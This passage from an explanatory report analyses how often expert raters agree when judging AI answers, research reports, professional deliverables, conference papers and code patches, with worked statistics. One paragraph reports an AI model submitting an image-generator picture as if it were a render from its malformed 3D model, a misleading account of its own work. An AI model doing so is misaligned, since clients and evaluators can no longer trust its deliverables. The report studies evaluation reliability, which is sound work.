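| Technology | 84% | 0.53 | 87% |
| History | 91% | 0.52 | 92% |
| Biology | 75% | 0.36 | 76% |
| Economics | 86% | 0.31 | 83% |
| Chemistry | 78% | 0.20 | 73% |
| Physics | 67% | 0.01 | 56% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that the repeated pairs had the same split of preferences as the field as a whole. By this estimate, economists agreed on more pairs than biologists did, although their alpha is lower. The economists nearly always preferred GPT-4, so chance alone would have produced most of their agreement. In history, raters would have preferred the Reddit answer in only one or two of the 14 or so repeated pairs, and a single changed vote could have changed alpha substantially.

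The physicists' 56% agreement is what two people would reach by chance if each picked GPT-4 at random two-thirds of the time. But 14 pairs are too few to conclude that physicists have no common standard, especially as the two physicists in the earlier study had a kappa of 0.50. Agreement was higher in history than in economics in both studies, which is weak evidence of a real difference between those two fields.

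The experts' notes also show which disagreements could be settled by checking a source. One Reddit answer called uranium a fairly rare element, and an expert marked this as false, citing the World Nuclear Association, which anyone can look up. Another expert called an analogy between internet traffic and the weight of a posted letter "terrible", a judgment no source can confirm or refute.

In a further test, Sachdeva and colleagues had a model revise answers, then asked annotators whether each revised answer was comprehensive and whether they preferred it to the original. Agreement averaged 0.83 on comprehensiveness and 0.31 on preference. For a dataset of ambiguous questions, the figures were 0.86 and 0.02, perhaps because people have little reason to prefer one of several correct answers. Annotators judged the same revised answers on both measures, so most of the gap between the measures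 comes from what they were asked.

### Physicians and the option of a tie

A narrower question doesn't always produce high agreement. Hosseini, Sin and colleagues (2024), in *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering*, had doctors compare pairs of AI answers to 400 health questions from the public, in four batches of 100. Two doctors from a group of three judged each batch. For each of six criteria, they could choose response A, response B, "tie" (equally good) or "neither" (equally bad). The table gives the percentage of questions on which the two doctors agreed, with kappa in brackets, calculated from the paper's published figures for observed and chance agreement.

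| Criterion | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 45% (0.27) | 36% (0.07) | 37% (0.10) | 49% (0.12) |
| Helpfulness | 47% (0.27) | 42% (0.13) | 23% (0.05) | 20% (0.01) |
| Risk of harm | 51% (0.21) | 50% (0.11) | 77% (0.15) | 81% (−0.06) |
| Reasoning | 40% (0.18) | 36% (0.04) | 17% (0.01) | 27% (0.00) |
| Efficiency | 32% (0.11) | 37% (0.09) | 26% (0.01) | 11% (0.00) |
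| Bias | 92% (0.20) | 95% (0.00) | 95% (0.00) | 95% (0.00) |

The high figures for bias come from skew, because the doctors found nearly every answer free of demographic bias.

On the other criteria, the doctors rarely contradicted each other outright. Over all four batches, they gave different verdicts in 1,239 of 2,400 cases, but one chose A and the other B in only 138 of those. In 80% of the disagreements, one doctor picked a winner and the other rated the answers equally good or equally bad. A patient would lose little if a system followed either doctor in these cases, but unweighted kappa counts them the same as opposite verdicts.

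The doctors also seem to have used the tie option very differently. On efficiency (whether an answer includes the important facts and leaves out the rest), actual and chance agreement in the fourth batch were both 11%. Chance agreement can't be lower than 25% when two raters use four options in the same proportions, so these two doctors must have used the options in very different proportions. Across all criteria in that batch, one doctor chose A and the other called a tie in 209 cases, while one chose B and the other called a tie in 32. One doctor probably called ties much more readily than the other. A short discussion of when to call a tie might have raised agreement considerably without changing anyone's medical opinion.

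The choice of models may also have affected agreement. The first two batches compared a small medical model with another small model and with GPT-4. The last two compared large models with each other, including a medical version of Llama 3.1 with the original, and their answers were probably harder to tell apart. The doctors were specialists in radiology and pathology, while the questions covered general consumer health. For these reasons, the low kappas are a poor estimate of how often two suitable physicians would disagree about medical advice.

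### Reference answers and trained raters

Agreement was much higher in a study that gave its raters a reference answer. *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 7,323 pairwise comparisons of answers, some in English and some in Chinese. Two raters independently judged each comparison and could call a tie. Their kappa was about 0.65, which would mean they agreed on about 77% of comparisons if the three verdicts were equally common.

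The ten raters had relevant backgrounds and could start only after their verdicts matched 90% of a 35-item practice set. For each question, they listed the key facts in a reference answer, checked which of the two responses contained them, and chose the more accurate and complete response. A comparison took about seven minutes, while experts in the study by Xu, Song and colleagues needed 15 to 30.

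This procedure leaves raters much less room to disagree. A rater with a list of facts doesn't have to decide what a good answer should cover, or whether clarity matters more than detail, because whoever wrote the reference has already decided. The Chinese references came from teachers and professors who set exam questions, but the English ones were top-ranked Reddit answers, which experts then checked. If such an answer leaves out something important, both raters will probably fail to credit a response that includes it.

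Fan and colleagues describe their comparisons as difficult, and they did pair answers with similar exam marks or upvotes. But they generated the AI answers with GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model. They explain that answers from stronger models would have been too hard for the raters to tell apart and would have raised the cost. The kappa of 0.65 may therefore not hold for the models people use now.

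Agreement can be high even without experts if the question is narrow enough. In *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers decide whether the documents supplied to a model supported each sentence of its answer fully, partly or not at all. With three ratings for each of about 4,000 sentences, alpha was 0.71, so people can be fairly consistent when they check whether documents support a claim. A well-supported answer can still be a bad one, for example if the documents are wrong or the answer covers only half of the question.

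### AI research reports

Research reports give experts more to disagree about than Reddit answers do, because they are longer, often combine many sources, and can leave things out in ways that only a specialist would notice. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), Hwang, Naik and colleagues hired four experts in computer science and one in mathematics to judge AI-written answers to real research questions. The experts read three reports at a time and gave them gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each set took 45 to 50 minutes to judge. Agreement was 55.0%.

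How poor that agreement is depends on how often the experts chose ties. If they never did, chance would give 50% agreement on any two reports and kappa would be 0.10. If they chose the first report, the second report and a tie equally often, chance would give 33% and kappa would be 0.33. The experts may also have agreed less because they were told to rely on their own preferences. Fan and colleagues instead told raters to look for accuracy and completeness.

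Expert agreement was somewhat higher on two benchmarks of research reports. In *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), three domain experts scored four reports on each of 50 tasks, and their agreement was 68.4%, according to a survey of benchmarks by Hwang and colleagues. For *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), which covers reports that combine text and images, twelve experts judged pairs of reports, with three experts on each pair. The researchers balanced the pairs by quality to avoid trivial comparisons, and the experts agreed 69.8% of the time.

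Research ideas, which are shorter but equally open-ended, gave a result closer to that of Hwang and colleagues. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), at least two experts judged each of 3,888 pairs of AI-generated ideas, and their agreement on overall quality was 56.8%.

| Study | Raters | What they did | Percent agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | 5 experts | Ranked three reports, ties allowed | 55.0% |
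| *Ideation Arena* | At least 2 per pair | Compared two research ideas, ties allowed | 56.8% |
| *DeepResearch Bench* | 3 per report | Scored each report | 68.4% |
| *MMDeepResearch-Bench* | 12 experts, 3 per pair | Gave an overall preference and a rough score | 69.8% |
| Lv and colleagues | 16 experts, at least 3 per pair | Chose the better report, no ties | 71.4% |

The two lowest figures come from studies that allowed ties, which can make a large difference. *Ideation Arena* had an alpha of about 0.60 with only 56.8% agreement, but in a forced choice that agreement would give a kappa of just 0.14. Ties can explain the difference if alpha was calculated with a tie as halfway between A and B, so that a tie against a win counted as a small disagreement. If a third of all verdicts were also ties, an alpha of 0.60 would mean that in every 100 comparisons about 40 were a tie against a win, and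 in only about 3 did the raters pick opposite winners. This would resemble the pattern among the physicians.

Disagreements on single pairs also had little effect on which AI systems ranked highest. *Ideation Arena* recalculated its ranking 200 times, each time with a random half of the experts, and the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.98 with the original. The study collected over 6,000 votes, enough for many individual differences to cancel out.

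The survey by Hwang and colleagues also lists higher figures for other benchmarks of long answers and reports. Agreement was 68% for OpenScholar, which covers scientific questions, and 84% for ResearchQA. For DeepResearchGym, kappa was 0.87, which in a forced choice corresponds to about 93% agreement. That is more than OpenAI's best labellers managed on the easiest summaries, most likely because many of the pairs contained one report that was plainly worse. Experts who agree on such pairs could still disagree about two good reports.

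### The effect of selection

The choice of items alone can change the agreement rate substantially. If a third of the pairs in a set are obvious enough for experts to agree 95% of the time, and the rest are close enough for them to agree only 60% of the time, overall agreement is 72%. With the same experts and standards, agreement falls to 60% if the researchers keep only the close pairs and rises to 83% if they make two-thirds of the set obvious. This 23-point range is nearly as wide as the 29-point gap between the 55% in Hwang and colleagues and the 84% in ResearchQA.

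Close pairs, like those Lv and colleagues used, are better for training a system to notice fine differences. Pairs sampled from real use would better show how often experts disagree in practice, and would probably include many easy cases.

The selection of raters is harder to correct for. A practice test removes people who are careless or don't know the subject, but it also removes competent people who value different things from the person who wrote the answer key. Both raise the agreement rate. For example, if a test for market analysts rewarded a preference for demand forecasts, the analysts who passed would agree with one another more than analysts in general do. To find out how much of the rise comes from removing careless raters, researchers would have to publish the verdicts of the people who failed as well.

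## Repeated ratings of professional documents and creative writing

Grading a business document can take much longer than grading a forum answer, because the grader may have to open a spreadsheet, check its formulas and read the accompanying slides. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's benchmark of paid professional work, such as revenue forecasts, competitive analyses and engineering redesigns. Experts graded work for 220 tasks, five from each of 44 occupations. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours.

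### How experts graded GDPval

Each grader had at least four years of full-time experience in the task's occupation and compared an AI model's work with a professional's, without labels to show which was which. Patwardhan and colleagues accepted about one applicant in ten and paid graders at least $40 an hour. A comparison took over an hour on average. Seven models attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, which makes about 2,000 comparisons per model.

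The graders could sometimes guess which work came from AI because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders who recognised AI writing and disliked it could have agreed with one another for reasons unrelated to quality.

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a score H, which is 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders of the same work,

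agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

A tie against a win therefore counts as half a disagreement. Averaged over all pairs of graders, agreement was 70.8%. (This leaves out 12 tasks that OpenAI's automated grader could not handle reliably.)

The half credit makes this figure hard to compare with those from other studies. The graders could have given identical verdicts anywhere from 42% of the time, if every disagreement involved a tie, to 71%, if they picked opposite winners in every disagreement. A grader who called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%.

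Chance also accounts for much of the 70.8%. Suppose graders prefer the professional's work in 50% of comparisons, prefer the model's in 40%, and call a tie in 10%. Two graders who voted at random in these proportions would get the following results.

| Verdicts of the two graders | Share of comparisons | Credit | Contribution to agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 42% | 1 | 42% |
| A tie and a winner | 18% | 0.5 | 9% |
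| Opposite winners | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 51% |

The chance-corrected figure is (0.708 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.40. This is close to the average kappa of 0.41 between pairs of raters in Lv and colleagues' study of research reports. Patwardhan and colleagues don't correct for chance themselves. They argue that kappa and alpha are less suitable because their three verdicts have a natural order, but weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha can both handle ordered verdicts.

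Vague instructions probably caused little of the disagreement, since experts rated 89% of the tasks as well specified. Differences in graders' priorities may have caused more. Graders often considered style, format and visual appeal as well as correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, so a grader who cares most about slide layout could easily disagree with one who checks the calculations first.

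### Agreement as models improve

The graders agreed most about the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues say this is because weak work is easier to tell from a professional's and graders are less likely to prefer it.

The second reason would raise percent agreement even if experts were no better at judging weak work. GPT-4o's win rate was 12.5% and GPT-5's was 39.0%. Leaving ties aside, two graders who voted at random in those proportions would agree 78% of the time about GPT-4o and 52% of the time about GPT-5. Agreement can therefore fall by 26 points as models improve, with no change in how well experts tell documents apart. It should rise again if a model starts to beat professionals as often as GPT-4o lost to them, because the verdicts will then be skewed in the model's favor.

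The win rates also support the first reason. When experts wrongly prefer GPT-4o's document, it counts as a win, so its win rate of 12.5% means that they made this mistake on at most 12.5% of its documents. If we ignore ties and assume that experts make mistakes independently, 70.8% agreement across all seven models implies an average error rate of at least 18%. On those assumptions, experts judged GPT-4o's work more accurately than the models' work in general.

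Hwang and colleagues found the same pattern in their study of AI-written research answers. Agreement was substantially higher when they compared only three systems that clearly differed in quality than when they compared all six, several of which were similar.

### The Remote Labor Index

If agreement is highest when AI work is weak, it should be very high on a benchmark where AI almost always fails. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects, mostly from an online marketplace, including architecture, video animation and product design. They gave AI agents the same briefs as the freelancers. Evaluators compared each agent's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, and the best agent passed only 2.5% of the projects.

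Many of the failures were obvious. About 36% of the AI deliverables were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. In one case, the agent produced an eight-second video when the brief specified eight minutes. The researchers told evaluators to stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw, and an evaluation took 11 minutes on average, compared with over an hour for GDPval. They also revised the instructions until agreement was high enough.

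With so few passes, evaluators would agree on most projects by chance. The share of the 94.4% agreement due to chance depends on how often individual evaluators passed a project.

| Projects that an evaluator passes | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa if agreement is 94.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | 94.6% | −0.03 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.41 |
| 10% | 82.0% | 0.69 |

The first row shows the lowest pass rate compatible with 94.4% agreement, because every disagreement includes one pass. Individual evaluators probably passed more projects than the official results show, since the researchers took a majority vote and then rechecked every pass to remove mistakes. The evaluators clearly agreed that most of the work was unacceptable, but it is unclear whether they agreed on which few projects deserved to pass.

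The researchers checked less thoroughly for wrongly rejected work. Two of them re-examined 50 randomly chosen evaluations and found no wrong rejections. With a sample of that size, the true rate could still be as high as 5.8% of evaluations, more than twice the best agent's pass rate.

Agreement was much lower when evaluators compared two AI deliverables. They could choose either one or call a tie, and they gave the same verdict 56.9% of the time. They chose opposite winners in only 5.9% of cases, so most disagreements were between a tie and a winner. Under GDPval's formula, these results would count as 75.5% agreement. If the three verdicts were equally common, chance agreement would be 56% and the chance-corrected figure would be about 0.45, close to GDPval's 0.40. The gap between the *Remote Labor Index*'s 94.4% and GDPval's 70.8% therefore doesn't show that the *Remote Labor Index* had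 better evaluators, because its evaluators were answering an easier question about weaker work.

Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement on acceptance to fall as AI work became more complex. Agents have since improved a lot, and the best pass rate reached 15.8% with the model Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates this result to July 2026 and gives 16.1%. If kappa were 0.41 both before and after this improvement, percent agreement on Fable 5's work would be only about 84%, because chance agreement falls as passes become more common. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page lists the new pass rates beside the original 94.4% agreement figure, which shouldn't be taken as a measure of agreement on the newer models' work.

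One of the newer deliverables shows how better-looking work can divide evaluators. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted a convincing picture of the finished room, but it had made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from the 3D model, which was crude and malformed. An evaluator who looked only at the picture might accept the work, while one who opened the 3D file would reject it. They would disagree because they checked different things, not because their tastes differed. Mazeika and colleagues suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time, which would help in a case like this but wouldn't settle a disagreement over whether layout matters more than detail.

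### Small differences between similar reports

In a study of medical research, two experts disagreed by more than the improvement they were supposed to measure. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked six AI models to plan an analysis of gene activity that could help predict which lung cancer patients respond to immunotherapy. Each model did this with and without access to a package of research instructions and tools. The package came from a collection belonging to AIPOCH, the company the researchers worked for. The two experts scored all 21 outputs from 1 to 7 without knowing which set-up had produced each one.

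Outputs made with the package averaged 5.50 and the others 5.11, a difference of 0.39 points. The two experts' scores for the same output differed by an average of 0.67 points. Single-rater reliability was −0.15, so the experts showed no agreement about which outputs were better.

Yao and colleagues treat the result as exploratory and warn that reliability estimates can turn negative in small samples when the outputs are similar, which seems to have happened here. A gap of 0.67 points on a seven-point scale is small, so the experts roughly agreed on how good the work was overall, but the outputs were too alike for them to agree on how to rank them.

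The 0.67-point disagreement between experts casts only limited doubt on the 0.39-point improvement, because the disagreement is between two people's scores for one output, while the improvement is a difference between group averages, where individual disagreements partly cancel. If the disagreements were random and roughly followed a bell curve, they would add a standard error of only about 0.19 points to the difference between the groups. The small sample is a stronger reason for doubt. There were only 21 outputs, and the 95% interval for the improvement ran from −0.04 to 0.90. On a single output, however, expert disagreement was large enough to hide an improvement of 0.39 points.

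Less specialised reviewers sometimes saw an improvement that the experts did not. For the model Kimi K2.6, the package raised the average score from reviewers with a general biomedical background by 1.68 points but did not change the experts' average. The comparison covers only three outputs, so it is weak evidence that the package made the work look better without making it sounder.

### Essays and stories

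In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961), 53 readers disagreed widely when they graded 300 essays by first-year college students on a nine-point scale. The readers included English teachers, scientists, lawyers, editors and business executives, and they had no common criteria. Every essay received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven. The median correlation between two readers' grades was 0.31.

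The range of grades makes the disagreement look worse than the correlation does, because 53 readers will nearly always include a few with unusual opinions. If readers had correlated at 0.70, and each reader's grades had a standard deviation of 2 points, an average essay would still have received about five or six different grades. But the actual correlation of 0.31 is low. If we treat it as single-rater reliability, someone who predicted the group's average opinion perfectly would correlate with one reader at only √0.31, or 0.56.

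More specific questions and expert raters led to higher agreement in a study of short stories. For *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2024) had ten creative writing experts assess 48 stories, with three experts per story. Twelve stories came from *The New Yorker*, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude wrote twelve each. The experts applied 14 yes-or-no tests of qualities such as originality and character development. The magazine's stories passed about 85% of the tests, while the models' stories passed 9%, 28% and 30%, respectively. The experts agreed moderately on individual tests, with a kappa of about 0.41.

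Most of that agreement could come from the gap between professional and AI stories. Suppose the experts could tell only which of the four sources a story came from, and passed it on each test at random, at that source's average rate. If all 14 tests were equally hard, the experts would agree on 69% of verdicts, compared with 53% by chance across the whole set, for a kappa of 0.34. The study is therefore good evidence that experts rated the magazine's stories far above those of the three models, but much weaker evidence that they would agree on which of two AI stories, or which of two *New Yorker* stories, was better.

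A later study included readers without training in writing. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared short passages by AI and by people from graduate writing programmes, all imitating award-winning authors. When the models worked from instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages, with an odds ratio of 0.13 for writing quality (1 means no preference, and lower values favour the humans). Lay readers' results were mixed.

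The experts' preference reversed after the researchers trained ChatGPT on individual authors' complete works. The odds ratio for quality rose to 1.87 in favour of the AI, and lay readers' preferences also moved towards the AI passages. The experts' earlier preference therefore did not reflect an objection to all AI writing. Lay readers were a better substitute for experts in this comparison than in the first, so a study that validates them on one kind of AI writing may not show that they can replace experts on another.

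Even the second result is an average over many passages. With an odds ratio of 1.87, there could still be many individual passages where experts preferred the human version or couldn't agree.

### A model's average and a single document

Random disagreement between experts has fairly little effect on a model's average win rate. With 220 tasks, a GDPval win rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of at most about 7 points, even if all nine verdicts on each task match, and about 2 points if the verdicts are independent. The win rate is still relative to the professionals who wrote the human versions, and others might be easier or harder to beat.

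Averaging doesn't remove the effect of mistakes, though. Suppose GPT-5's work was really better than the professional's in 32% of comparisons, and graders chose the better document 80% of the time. They would choose GPT-5's work correctly in 25.6% of all comparisons (0.32 × 0.8) and mistakenly in another 13.6% (0.68 × 0.2). The total is about 39%, which was GPT-5's reported win rate. Random mistakes pull win rates towards 50%, so the gap between a model and professionals looks smaller than it is, whichever is ahead.

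A verdict on one document is much less certain. Suppose two experts agree on 70% of forced choices, which is about the same level of agreement as in GDPval after correcting for chance. If all the documents are equally hard to judge, a second panel of three experts will reverse the first panel's majority on 16% of them. If 40% are obvious and experts are equally likely to choose either option on the rest, the figure is 30%.

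Patwardhan and colleagues saw this uncertainty when they asked other experts to re-rate work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's. In 23% of these new ratings, the expert preferred GPT-5's version. Random disagreement would produce about as many reversals, since with 70.8% agreement, a 39% win rate and no ties, a second grader should prefer GPT-5's version in 24% of the cases it had lost.

The other ratings varied widely in severity. Raters judged GPT-5's work acceptable but weaker than the professional's in about 48% of them, unfit for use in 26%, and catastrophic in 3%, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. The win rate counts all of these equally as losses. A company that wants to use a particular document has to have it checked to find out which kind of loss it might be.

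## Independent reviews of the same code and the same research papers

The 16% to 30% chance that a second panel would reverse a verdict on a business document is an estimate from individual votes. Measuring it requires repeating the whole review with different people. The organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, did this for research papers in 2014 and 2021 by sending the same papers to two separate committees.

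### Two committees for the same paper

At NeurIPS, at least three reviewers normally read a paper, score it and discuss it. An area chair then weighs their reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection. In 2014 the organisers randomly chose about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions and had them reviewed twice this way, with no reviewers in common. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the experiment, analysed its results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues describe a larger repetition in 2021 in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). The 2021 committees did not know that anyone else was reviewing the same paper, but the authors did, and the organisers told them to answer each set of reviews independently.

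| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Split decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Split decisions expected by chance | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Accepted papers that the other committee did not accept | 49% | 51% |

People often quote two results from these experiments: the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted ones. Both figures describe the same split decisions, but the second is higher because it leaves out the many papers that both committees rejected. If the committees had accepted papers at random, at the 2021 acceptance rate, each would have rejected 77% of the papers the other accepted.

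The slightly lower share of splits in 2021 doesn't show that reviewing had become more consistent. Authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing their reviews, and the 23.0% figure includes these as agreements, although neither committee reached a decision on them. Without them, the share is 26.6%. Both committees would probably have rejected most of the withdrawn papers, so the best estimate lies between the two figures.

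Many of the splits were close calls. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that could easily go the other way, and when Beygelzimer and colleagues stopped counting most such splits, the rate of splits fell to 16.0%. But on 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous, so anyone who saw only one committee's reviews would have thought the case was clear.

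The committees agreed even less about which papers were outstanding. For the 2021 conference, one committee chose 29 papers for talks or short "spotlight" presentations and the other chose 25, with only three in common. Their decisions matched on about 95% of all papers, because both committees selected neither format for nearly all of them, but kappa was only 0.08.

A flaw in the experiment could have added to the disagreement, because some authors put more effort into answering the committee that seemed more likely to accept their paper. In 50 cases they commented only on the copy with the higher score. But the conference accepted only two of those 50 papers, so this can't explain many of the splits.

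### Individual reviewers and whole committees

Repeated ratings show how much individual reviewers differ. Duplicate review also captures variation in reviewer assignment, discussion and the area chair's judgment. This extra variation seems to have been substantial at NeurIPS.

Cortes and Lawrence split each 2014 score into the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's general generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. After they removed generosity, quality and personal opinion each accounted for about half of the variance, which makes single-rater reliability 0.50. They consider this consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores.

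But 0.50 is the expected correlation between two individual reviewers. Under the classical model, the average scores of two three-person committees should correlate at about 0.75:

1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) = 0.75

Here 1.28 is the variance in quality and 1.27 is the variance in personal opinion. The observed 0.55 has a standard error of 0.065, so it is well below 0.75. Reviewers on the same committee apparently agreed for reasons that did not apply to the other committee.

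Discussion may be one of those reasons. Suppose three reviewers give a paper 4, 6 and 8, then talk and all settle on 6. They now agree, but another committee that started with 3, 4 and 5 is no more likely to reach 6. In 2021 the correlation between the two committees' average scores barely rose, from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 after it.

Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, tried to predict the rate of split decisions from ordinary review scores, without a second committee. The method estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the papers and how much from the reviewers. It then simulates two sets of reviewers for each paper and uses a rule learned from past decisions to turn each set's scores into an acceptance or rejection. With four reviewers per paper, the method predicted splits on 21.9% of papers, compared with 26.6% of the papers not withdrawn in the 2021 experiment.

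Ordinary scores therefore made the process look more repeatable than it was. Huang suggests that discussion partly explains the gap, because the method counts reviewers' convergence as a real difference in quality between papers. Random variation in the final decisions could also explain it, since adding some to the simulation raised the prediction to 25.7%.

According to Huang, the 2014 and 2021 experiments are still the only direct measurements of this kind. Huang's method gives split rates of 20–25% for ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, from 2017 to 2025, with no clear trend. These are exploratory estimates by a single researcher, and they may be too low for the same reasons as the NeurIPS prediction.

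In a more recent experiment at a third conference, ICML, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) randomly assigned reviewers to a strict or a permissive policy on the use of language models. At least one reviewer from each group read each of 940 papers. The reviews written under the two policies can be compared, but no second committee decided whether to accept the papers.

### Review scores and later citations

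Two committees can agree and both be wrong, so about seven years later Cortes and Lawrence also checked how many citations the 2014 papers had received. They used the logarithm of the citation count so that a few highly cited papers would not dominate. The correlation between review scores and citations was 0.05 for the 414 accepted papers, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 for the 680 rejected papers they could find online.

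According to the study, the review process was good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones. "Good" is an overstatement, because the correlation between scores and citations was 0.22, so scores account for only about 5% of the variation in citations. One rejected paper later received more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

The contrast between accepted and rejected papers may also come partly from selection, because nearly all accepted papers have high scores. If scores varied half as much among accepted papers as among rejected ones, a correlation of 0.22 would fall to about 0.11 even if reviewers judged both groups equally well. The observed correlation of 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05, is not far below that.

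Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, since a sound paper on an unpopular topic may get few. Among accepted papers, citations correlated more strongly with reviewers' confidence in their own reviews (0.25) than with the scores they gave. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and a paper more likely to be cited.

### AI-run research judged by the original authors

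Some developers test AI systems by submitting AI-written papers to conferences. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) consider this a weak test, partly because of the NeurIPS results. Some papers get accepted by chance alone, and a developer can submit many and report only the successes.

A more thorough review covered fewer papers. AI agents received the central research question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, along with six days and $3,000 worth of access to the model Claude Opus 4.8. They could not see the original papers. The original researchers, who had already spent months on the same questions, graded the agents' work as if it were a conference submission. One of the agents' papers scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The reviewers objected to poorly chosen data, conclusions that went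 beyond the evidence, and dense writing.

These reviewers knew the subject better than most conference reviewers would, but they also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Each paper has only one overall score, so agreement can't be calculated.

A second reviewer would probably have rejected both papers too. At NeurIPS in 2021, one committee accepted 14.9% of the papers that the other did not accept. That figure includes many borderline papers, while these two scored at the bottom of the scale. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance either. If the papers had been closer to the acceptance threshold, one review by someone who knew where they came from would have been much weaker evidence.

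The study's researchers agreed that the agents had failed but disagreed about why. Some blamed a lack of creativity, while others blamed poor judgment or a tendency to get stuck on an early idea.

### Different lists of problems

Two reviewers can both be right and still list different problems, because neither finds everything. Suppose a code change contains ten real defects, any one of which is reason enough to send it back, and each reviewer has a 40% chance of noticing each defect. Together they will find, on average, 6.4 defects, but only 1.6 of these, or 25%, will be on both lists. Yet each reviewer has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one defect, so they will almost always agree that the change needs more work. Someone who compared only their comments would badly underestimate how often they reach the same verdict.

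If the change has only one defect, the same reviewers will disagree about the verdict 48% of the time, because one spots the defect and the other misses it. This disagreement comes from oversight rather than taste, so it should disappear once the reviewer who missed the defect is shown it. An AI tool that points out bugs might also reduce it.

Both kinds of disagreement occurred at NeurIPS. In 2021 Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the area chairs to explain the split decisions, and received answers about 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of responses, the area chair said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed.

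One set of committees flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. The committees may have noticed different problems, or noticed the same ones and disagreed about whether they needed a formal review.

Reviewers can also agree that a problem exists but disagree about how serious it is. The 2021 conference generally accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw. It rejected four papers for this reason. On two others, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, and the conference accepted both on condition that the authors made changes. Two cases are too few to estimate an agreement rate.

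### Whether a reported defect is real

Experts also disagree about whether something is a defect at all. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), five specialists reviewed 24 reported mismatches between a set of programs and the documents describing what they do. The specialists could label each mismatch genuine or a false positive, or say they couldn't tell. On the 18 mismatches that all five decided, pairs of specialists agreed 61% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.13, and all five agreed on only six.

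The reviewers had links to the code and the relevant passages, so they could check what a program did. They disagreed partly about which details a specification for a modern replacement should keep. For example, if an old program shows an error message in a particular place on the screen and the specification omits its position, a reviewer who wants an exact copy would call the omission a defect, while one who expects a new screen design would not.

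Agreement was much higher when raters had fixed material to compare. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) uses automated checks to test whether AI-written code follows a project's own rules. Two raters audited 150 of these checks and agreed on whether to accept a check 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.72. For example, they could decide whether a check matched a rule by comparing it with the project's sentence stating that rule. They disagreed most often about whether a check applied more broadly than the rule was meant to.

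Low agreement among human raters about code can make it impossible to evaluate an automated reviewer. *VeeReview* (2026) tested a tool that assesses how well a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) matches each development step with a suitable check. Human raters classified 25 pull requests to provide a reference standard, but their agreement (kappa) was only 0.154, below the study's minimum of 0.61. The tool also missed its target of 80% agreement with the raters, but because the reference standard was so unreliable, it is unclear how much of that failure was due to the tool.

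### Whether to accept a change

Experts seem to agree more about whether a patch, or small code change, fixes a specific problem. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), raters examined security patches written by two AI systems, Codex and Kumushi. They first identified the cause of each flaw, then decided whether the patch removed the cause or only the symptom. Agreement was 81% for Codex and 86% for Kumushi, with kappas of 0.57 and 0.62.

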